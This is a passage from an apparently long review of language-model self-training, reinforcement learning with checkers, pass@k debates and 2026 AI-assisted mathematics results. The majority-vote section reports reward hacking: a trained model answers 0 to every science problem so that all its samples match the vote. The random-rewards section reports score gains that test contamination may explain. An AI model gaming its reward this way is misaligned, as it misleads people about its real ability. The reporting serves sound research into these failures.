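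On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41 per cent correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that judging an answer to such a question takes the same knowledge as answering it, so judging adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models on paraphrases of them. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. When they were then trained on other facts, they kept the ability to judge answers for longer than the ability to give them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them.

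These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. If the gap is widest for half-learned facts, an average over many trivia questions can hide it. The tests also differed. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, which are probably harder for the models to reject.

Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct, so their own judgement could not have filtered the old ones out.

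Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Single answers became more accurate, but the models became less likely to get at least one of many answers right. The researchers suggest that the models rejected some rare but correct answers, which then became rarer still. Part of the improvement in the first round came from models learning to write answers in the required format, not from better mathematics.

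### How self-training sharpens a model's preferences

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-training as "sharpening", which means moving probability towards the answers that the model already rates most highly. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability p that the base model gives it. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the base model. The best solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to

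p × exp((log p)/β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, this squares every probability, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent and a single wrong answer 45 per cent, the right answer's new probability is

0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.3025 / 0.505 = 60 per cent

If the right answer starts at 45 per cent, it falls to 40 per cent. Repeating the step from the new model each time widens the difference:

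| Probability of the right answer | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 45% | 40% | 31% | 17% |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is true, so sharpening, like sampling at a low temperature, makes systematic errors more frequent. If a model gave the old, incorrect count of 48 human chromosomes 95 per cent of the time, one step of sharpening would raise that to 99.7 per cent.

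When the answer is a single token, squaring its probability is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. For longer answers the two differ, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's solutions to a problem start with "Let", divided equally among ten different solutions, while the other 40 per cent are identical and start with "Since". Always taking the most probable token leads to a "Let" solution with a probability of 6 per cent, even though the "Since" solution is the most probable overall, at 40 per cent.

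A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable whole answer can take an impractical amount of searching. Huang and colleagues propose that this gap is one source of the "hidden knowledge" that self-training brings out. They tested the idea by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat taking the most probable token at each step. Training on the selected answers also improved performance in the cases they tried, so a model can learn to give better answers without sampling 50 each time.

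### Majority votes as a reward

Another way to get a reward from a model is to sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a model that also wrote its own questions. The model in Absolute Zero had also written its own problems, but those were programming problems, and Python supplied the correct answers. Chen and colleagues gave their model only a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. A question earned 1 point if some but not all of its answers matched.

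For programming, where running code is easier than writing it, the model wrote five tests with each problem, and the reward was the share of tests that a solution passed. The researchers also trained a version with rewards for the format of answers alone. All the models had 3 billion weights:

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
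| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Programming problems | 32.0% | Not tested | 39.1% |

In multiplication, most of the gain depended on the vote. In algebra, the format reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained, and the remaining difference is about five questions on a 100-question test.

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the questions it has to answer, rewarding answers that match the model's own majority vote instead of using the answer key. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that a model trained this way can do better than the majority vote of the model it started from, and almost as well as one trained on the correct answers.

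This is possible partly because a wrong majority doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose three of eight answers agree on the same wrong number and the other five are all different and also wrong. The five correctly get no reward, so only the three matching answers are rewarded wrongly. In mathematics, how often a model gives an answer is also a useful guide to whether it is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers from a small Qwen model to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The most frequent answers were mostly right, the rarest were mostly wrong, and those in between were mixed.

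But training on votes can also fail badly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. In one experiment from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), performance improved at first and then fell sharply. The majority answers had become steadily less accurate before the fall, and leaving out the wrong ones kept training stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar decline in three Qwen models.

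A model can also earn the full reward by making its answers agree regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on science problems. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All its sampled answers were 0, so they all matched the majority.

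*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that majority votes will remain useful as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a typical single answer. Without an answer key, however, it is hard to know when that stops being true. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says it is still unclear when training on these votes works. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes in each round of training, and how checking answers with an outside tool can stop this.

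### Why random rewards can raise scores

A higher score after self-training doesn't prove that the model's judgements were informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer competition, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

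One explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) created new calculation problems to avoid this overlap. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on them, but random or deliberately wrong rewards produced small, unstable gains at best.

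Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, the limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. They argue that with random rewards, clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happen to help it with mathematics. Others find this effect too small to explain the gains, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the contamination explanation, because its own training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorised the test problems.

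*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested what a prompt contributes when the rewards are random. It trained an OLMo model on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction changed the effect of training, although the rewards did not depend on correctness. The paper suggests that random rewards can make a model's existing capabilities more usable.

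Many experiments with majority votes also used Qwen models and older mathematics tests. To show that the votes themselves helped, researchers need to compare them with random or format rewards, preferably on problems written after the model was trained.

### Errors that a model misses in its own text

A model could also reread and correct a single answer instead of comparing many. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models miss errors in their own text that they would catch elsewhere. He placed the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In the second case, the model continued the answer as if it had written the error itself. The tests ranged from 286 trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems.

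Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is the user's, but 28 per cent when it appears to be its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent.

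Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the mistake but did not use it. Tsui attributes this to the examples used for fine-tuning after pretraining. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" rarely appear in ordinary collections of model answers but are common in text written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

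The planted errors were often much easier to spot than the ones models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Prompting a model to check its work can therefore correct some mistakes, but probably only a small share of those it makes naturally.

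### Training on unselected output

The methods above select or score a model's answers before training on them. Without selection, repeated training on model output can lead to model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on an initial corpus, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. The models gradually lost the rare parts of the original distribution.

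Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 3,000 texts that a model writes. A sample of 3,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it ((1 − 1/3,000)^3,000 = 0.37). A model that exactly matched the frequencies in a sample without the phrase would never use it, and neither would later models trained the same way on that model's output.

*Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this process must eventually make any language model collapse, because each generation adds errors to those of the last. In the paper's experiments, later generations produced increasingly repetitive text. Eventually, even after further training on real data, they did no better on other tasks than models that started from random weights.

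The proof assumes that each generation learns only from the previous one's output. Developers can instead keep the original data and add generated text to it, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that this can reduce collapse. Song and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gillman and colleagues showing that a reliable verifier can help prevent collapse. An outside verifier, unlike the model's own samples, can add information about which texts are right.

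In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) examined which features of language disappear when models learn from their own output. Liu trained five models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights, over eleven generations, counting the original models as the first. Each new generation learned from 3,000 texts written by the previous one, with no human text added. In the smallest model, GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92 per cent and passive constructions by 56 per cent. Common measures of complexity, including the depth of sentence structure, rose, so they would not have revealed the loss.

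Liu argues that constructions with more nested grammatical relations disappear faster. Across all five models, the depth of nesting predicted the rate of decline better than a feature's original frequency did, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. The pattern was not statistically significant in GPT-2 alone, and exclamation marks, which Liu puts at the shallowest level, still fell by 99 per cent. Since the models were small and received no further human text, the results don't show what happens when developers mix generated text into a large human corpus.

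Self-generated text can also be useful in pretraining. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes a method that starts with a fixed amount of human text and has a model generate more text for its own pretraining. Yang reports that this improved the model's basic abilities without help from an existing chatbot. If a chatbot had written the extra text, the improvement could have come from knowledge the chatbot had learned elsewhere. Another of Yang's methods expands a small specialised collection into many varied texts, because models learn poorly from a fact they have seen only a few times. The extra texts can spell out connections that the original only implies, but they can't provide reliable evidence about anything the original doesn't cover.

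## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

A checker can only reward answers that the model produces, so researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a checker gives a model new abilities or only makes it use abilities from pretraining more reliably. Their main test is to give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after this training. In this debate, "base model" means the model before reinforcement learning, even if developers had already fine-tuned it.

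### Better with one attempt, worse with many

The test uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's score on a set of problems is its average over all of them. Suppose there are two problems, and the base model solves each in 5 per cent of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one problem in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The base model scores higher when each model has 14 or more attempts per problem.

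*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossing in models with 7 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

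The researchers also trained a Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
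| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With 256 attempts, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 early in training, but it later fell behind on both tests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH-500 with 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. In their results, the base model often overtakes the trained model as the number of attempts increases, but not always.

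"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. As further evidence, it reports that on two problems the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's answers. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so training can extend what a small model can solve. But R1 is a larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show where R1's abilities came from.

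AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves, but a language model needs pretraining to find any right answers. Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining also restricts the search, because answers very different from the base model's are usually nonsense.

### The "invisible leash"

Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash". They analyse an ideal form of reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with the usual penalty for drifting from the base model. If the base model is right with probability c, the best solution raises this probability to

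e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

where a weaker penalty means a larger β. The probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor. An answer with zero probability would therefore stay impossible, but language models rule out no permitted text completely. Suppose c is one in a million and e^β is 1,000. The new probability is about one in a thousand, and the chance of finding a right answer in 1,000 attempts rises from 0.1 to 63 per cent. Reinforcement learning can thus put an answer within practical reach without making anything possible that was strictly impossible before.

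In this ideal form, pass@k can never fall, so the crossing must come from differences between this form and real training. Real training samples a small group of answers per problem, and with the group-relative update, the model learns nothing from a problem when all of its sampled answers are wrong. Real training also changes weights that all problems share, so training on one problem may make the model worse at another.

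### What longer training adds

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities if it continues for long enough. Their method, ProRL, tries to keep the model's answers varied during long training, partly by resetting the reference model at intervals. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL researchers expect the crossing only in subjects that the base model already knows well. Four of them also worked on the "invisible leash" study, which tested their models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows some of the results for the first version of ProRL:

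| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Many attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring graphs with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

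In graph colouring, the model must colour points so that no two connected points have the same colour. ProRL stayed ahead on graphs with 20 points. The base model solved only 41 per cent of these with 1,024 attempts, but it was catching up quickly as the number of attempts grew. The evidence for ProRL is stronger on a planning task called boxnet. With 16,384 attempts, ProRL solved 49 per cent of the questions and the base model 35 per cent, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

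Losses were more common than gains overall. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics and other subjects, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics. Some gains may reflect answer format, because ProRL had trained on tasks like those in the table and the base model often wrote answers that the checker couldn't read. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could.

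Some of the losses may be avoidable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, after training, the model could solve some that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. Over time, it also lost the ability to solve others, which increasingly offset these gains, so the overall score can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it.

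*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also tried to prevent losses by protecting problems that the base model can solve only occasionally. Most of the benefit came from keeping those problems solvable. The paper says solving new ones would take something more, such as a stronger teacher, search, tools or a curriculum that starts with easier problems.

### How little it can take to bring out an ability

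Several papers from 2026 found that base models were already close to their versions trained with reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. This alone could bring its performance close to that of the version with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can't teach a model mathematics, so the base model must already have had much of the ability but rarely started its answers in a way that used it.

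*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature 0 but solved after training. When the researchers sampled the base model at random, it was right in 23.5 per cent of single attempts and solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. However, these problems were already easy enough for the base model to solve, so they couldn't have revealed a new ability. The study also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

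*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally and concluded that reinforcement learning changed the models' output probabilities but not these representations.

### Learning to combine skills

To rule out skills that a model picked up in pretraining, some researchers invent new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up functions that change strings of letters. If one function reverses a string and another doubles each letter, for example, applying both to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". The model first learned the separate functions by predicting text. Reinforcement learning on combinations then taught it to solve combinations it had not practised, including ones with more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic steps the model already knew. Training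 the model to predict text from the same data produced none of these results.

To learn to combine functions, the models had to practise on problems that included combinations. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for operations on lists and other data structures. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a 4 into [1, 2, 3], and another practised series of operations in which every step depended on the one before. Practice on single operations brought little or no improvement on series, but practice on series improved both. The practice problems were of length 5 to 10, but the models trained on series also did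 better than their base models on problems of up to length 30.

Researchers still disagree about how much a model must know before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from solving problems with two parts to solving problems with three to five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Knowing how to solve the parts separately wasn't enough. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that the models differed in how often they combined skills by chance before reinforcement learning, since a model that never does so gets no reward.

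The results also depend on how new the required combination is. Park, Kaur and Arora (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, 2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, as in 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve problems with more numbers than in training, using structures they had not practised. *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, found large gains on single skills but limited gains on combinations. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

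*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. A long solution is right only if every step is right, so small improvements in accuracy per step compound. Suppose a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time. It solves a five-step problem in 17 per cent of its attempts, which is often enough to learn from, but a 50-step problem only about once in 56 million attempts. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy per step to 95 per cent, it solves the 50-step problem in 8 per cent of its attempts. The model can now solve a problem that it practically never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

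### What pass@k can and can't show

When a problem has few possible answers, lucky guesses can raise pass@k substantially at large k. A program that picked at random from 20 answers would have a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent, the same as the base model in the example with two problems. This may explain part of ProRL's apparent loss on family relationships, since there are a limited number of words for relatives. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64 per cent of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each.

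Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossing also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole effect. But Wu and colleagues cite other work in which reinforcement learning looks better when an answer counts only if its reasoning is also correct.

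The value of many attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise the right one. To solve all the questions in a task about dice, the base model needed 8,192 attempts per question, while ProRL needed 32. A user with a proof assistant could check thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Without a checker, the user couldn't pick out the right answer from thousands of wrong ones, so the model's accuracy on a single attempt would matter much more.

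Most of these studies also used small open models and short training runs. The longest run that Yue and colleagues did themselves had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, although steps can differ in size. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the strongest models because their developers generally keep the base models private.

To show that reinforcement learning creates abilities, researchers would need problems that the base model still fails after very many attempts, even with worked examples or a helpful opening. The trained model would have to solve them by sound reasoning and keep its lead as both models get more attempts per problem.

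To show that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, researchers would need to match the trained model's performance using the base model without further training. They would have to do this on long problems where guessing fails, and for models trained with much more reinforcement learning than most studies have used. Getting one correct answer from the base model in thousands of attempts would not be enough, because it would not explain how the trained model learned to find that answer reliably.

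## What have models discovered in mathematics?

Mathematics offers the clearest test of whether a model can make a discovery, because a proof assistant can check a proof that no person has seen. During 2026, AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, the most famous being the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Researchers still have to establish separately that each solution is new.

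### How to tell whether a solution is new

GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which was a useful literature search but not a discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems, which were listed as open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website. Bloom replied that he had listed them as open only because he did not know of any solutions.

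First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, avoided this difficulty by using ten problems from leading mathematicians, who had solved them in their own research but had not yet released the solutions. A model could not have read the solutions, and the organisers had proofs to compare with its attempts. Success would show that a model can prove something unfamiliar, although mathematicians had already proved it.

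OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model, still in training, on all ten problems. After hearing from experts, OpenAI judged that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It also believed the model's proof of problem 2 at first, but later concluded from the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that the proof was wrong.

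The model had some help. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them, and passed drafts between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts to submit. Only experts could make that choice, so the five successes reflect the work of both the model and its helpers. OpenAI acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would need a cleaner procedure.

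### A disproof that mathematicians built on

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. With enough points, finer grids can have more. A point far from the edge has four others at a distance of exactly 1 when the spacing is 1, but 12 when the spacing is 1/5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4².

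Erdős used large grids of this kind to show that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε > 0.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof while evaluating the model on open problems. It also lists five papers by mathematicians and computer scientists that followed from this work. In one, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture held that, for a large set of n numbers, the number of different sums of two members and the number of different products of two members can't both be far below n². If a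 number can be paired with itself, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Evenly spaced numbers produce few different sums, and numbers with a constant ratio produce few different products.

Another of the five papers is about how long a computer needs to find the two points furthest apart. These papers show that people understood the model's result well enough to apply it to other questions, which a formal check alone would not have shown.

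### Ten results for about $2,000

In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI chose problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. The problems came from many fields, including sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory and the mathematics behind cryptography.

One of the results concerns joining every pair of points in a set with a line in one of k colours, so that no triangle has three sides of the same colour. This is possible for at most 5 points with two colours and at most 16 with three. Mathematicians knew that the maximum number of points grows at least exponentially with k. According to OpenAI, the model proved that it grows faster than any exponential, which settles another of Erdős's problems.

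Another result from a model settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only point inside them with whole-number coordinates, and it gives their maximum volume in n dimensions as (n + 1)ⁿ/n!. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) and centre of mass (0, 0).

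OpenAI says the model generated the mathematical arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs but declined to claim human authorship, saying this would misrepresent how the proofs were produced. It also published the model's account of its thinking for each solution.

The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, an average of $200 each, at the rates OpenAI charges for its Sol model. This does not include writing the manuscripts, translating the proofs into Lean or training the model. OpenAI describes the ten problems in the announcement as a selection, so if the model failed on many others, the cost per success was higher. GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that technology companies are spending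 tens of millions of dollars on computing power for mathematics.

### Navier–Stokes and a dispute over credit

In September, OpenAI claimed its first solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and by 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow:

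∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A simpler equation, dy/dt = y², shows how this could happen. If y starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The term (u·∇)u is also quadratic and can make a flow speed up in a similar way, but viscosity counteracts this. The official problem allows examples in which a smooth outside force helps drive the flow.

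OpenAI's result was an example of this forced kind. HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii* reports that its model took less than four days to find it. The approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Mathematicians widely regard finding such a breakdown as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

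Buckmaster had heard about OpenAI's project and saw similarities to his own work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster accused Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". A formal check of the proof can't settle such a dispute, because it shows whether the steps are valid but not where the ideas came from.

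The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. But according to GeekWeek, critics accused OpenAI of giving earlier researchers too little credit, and in December experts were still less confident in the Navier–Stokes proof than in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

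On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went further, claiming in a 79-page paper that a fluid that starts calm can reach infinite speed with no outside force (f = 0). The claim was plausible but still unconfirmed a few days later, when Hindustan Times reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends, and that nobody outside their team had confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem.

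### Hundreds of manuscripts, and half of a prize problem

In early October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. HotNews.ro reports that they solve 377 problems, so there are fewer separate discoveries than manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. No group of experts could read this much new mathematics in a few weeks, so formal proofs matter more here than they would for a single result.

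On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree very closely with experiments. To solve the prize problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, without any approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the theory's existence.

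OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the result. According to Mint, they checked that the Lean version, which has about a million lines, matched the actual problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They published this version but not the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they said they did not fully understand. OpenAI chose the physicists, but anyone can now examine the code.

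The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to write the official problem statement, told Mint that the only obvious obstacle to Balaban's programme was its great complexity. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He called the proof a "very important milestone", but expects a proof of the mass gap to take much longer, because the model would have no comparable work to build on.

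### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

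These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for the number of primes below x is less than √x × ln x / (8π) for any x from 2,657 upwards. For one million, that limit is about 550. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of other results by assuming the hypothesis or a generalised version of it.

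In August, Anthropic had already asked an internal research version of its model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude did not prove it, but raised the best known lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

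### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge, who had used an internal version of Claude, released a proof on 20 November as an archive of Lean code with a four-page note. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October. On 20 October he turned to a question about the distribution of primes, and on 15 November he and Claude combined several methods in the decisive step. A day later they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

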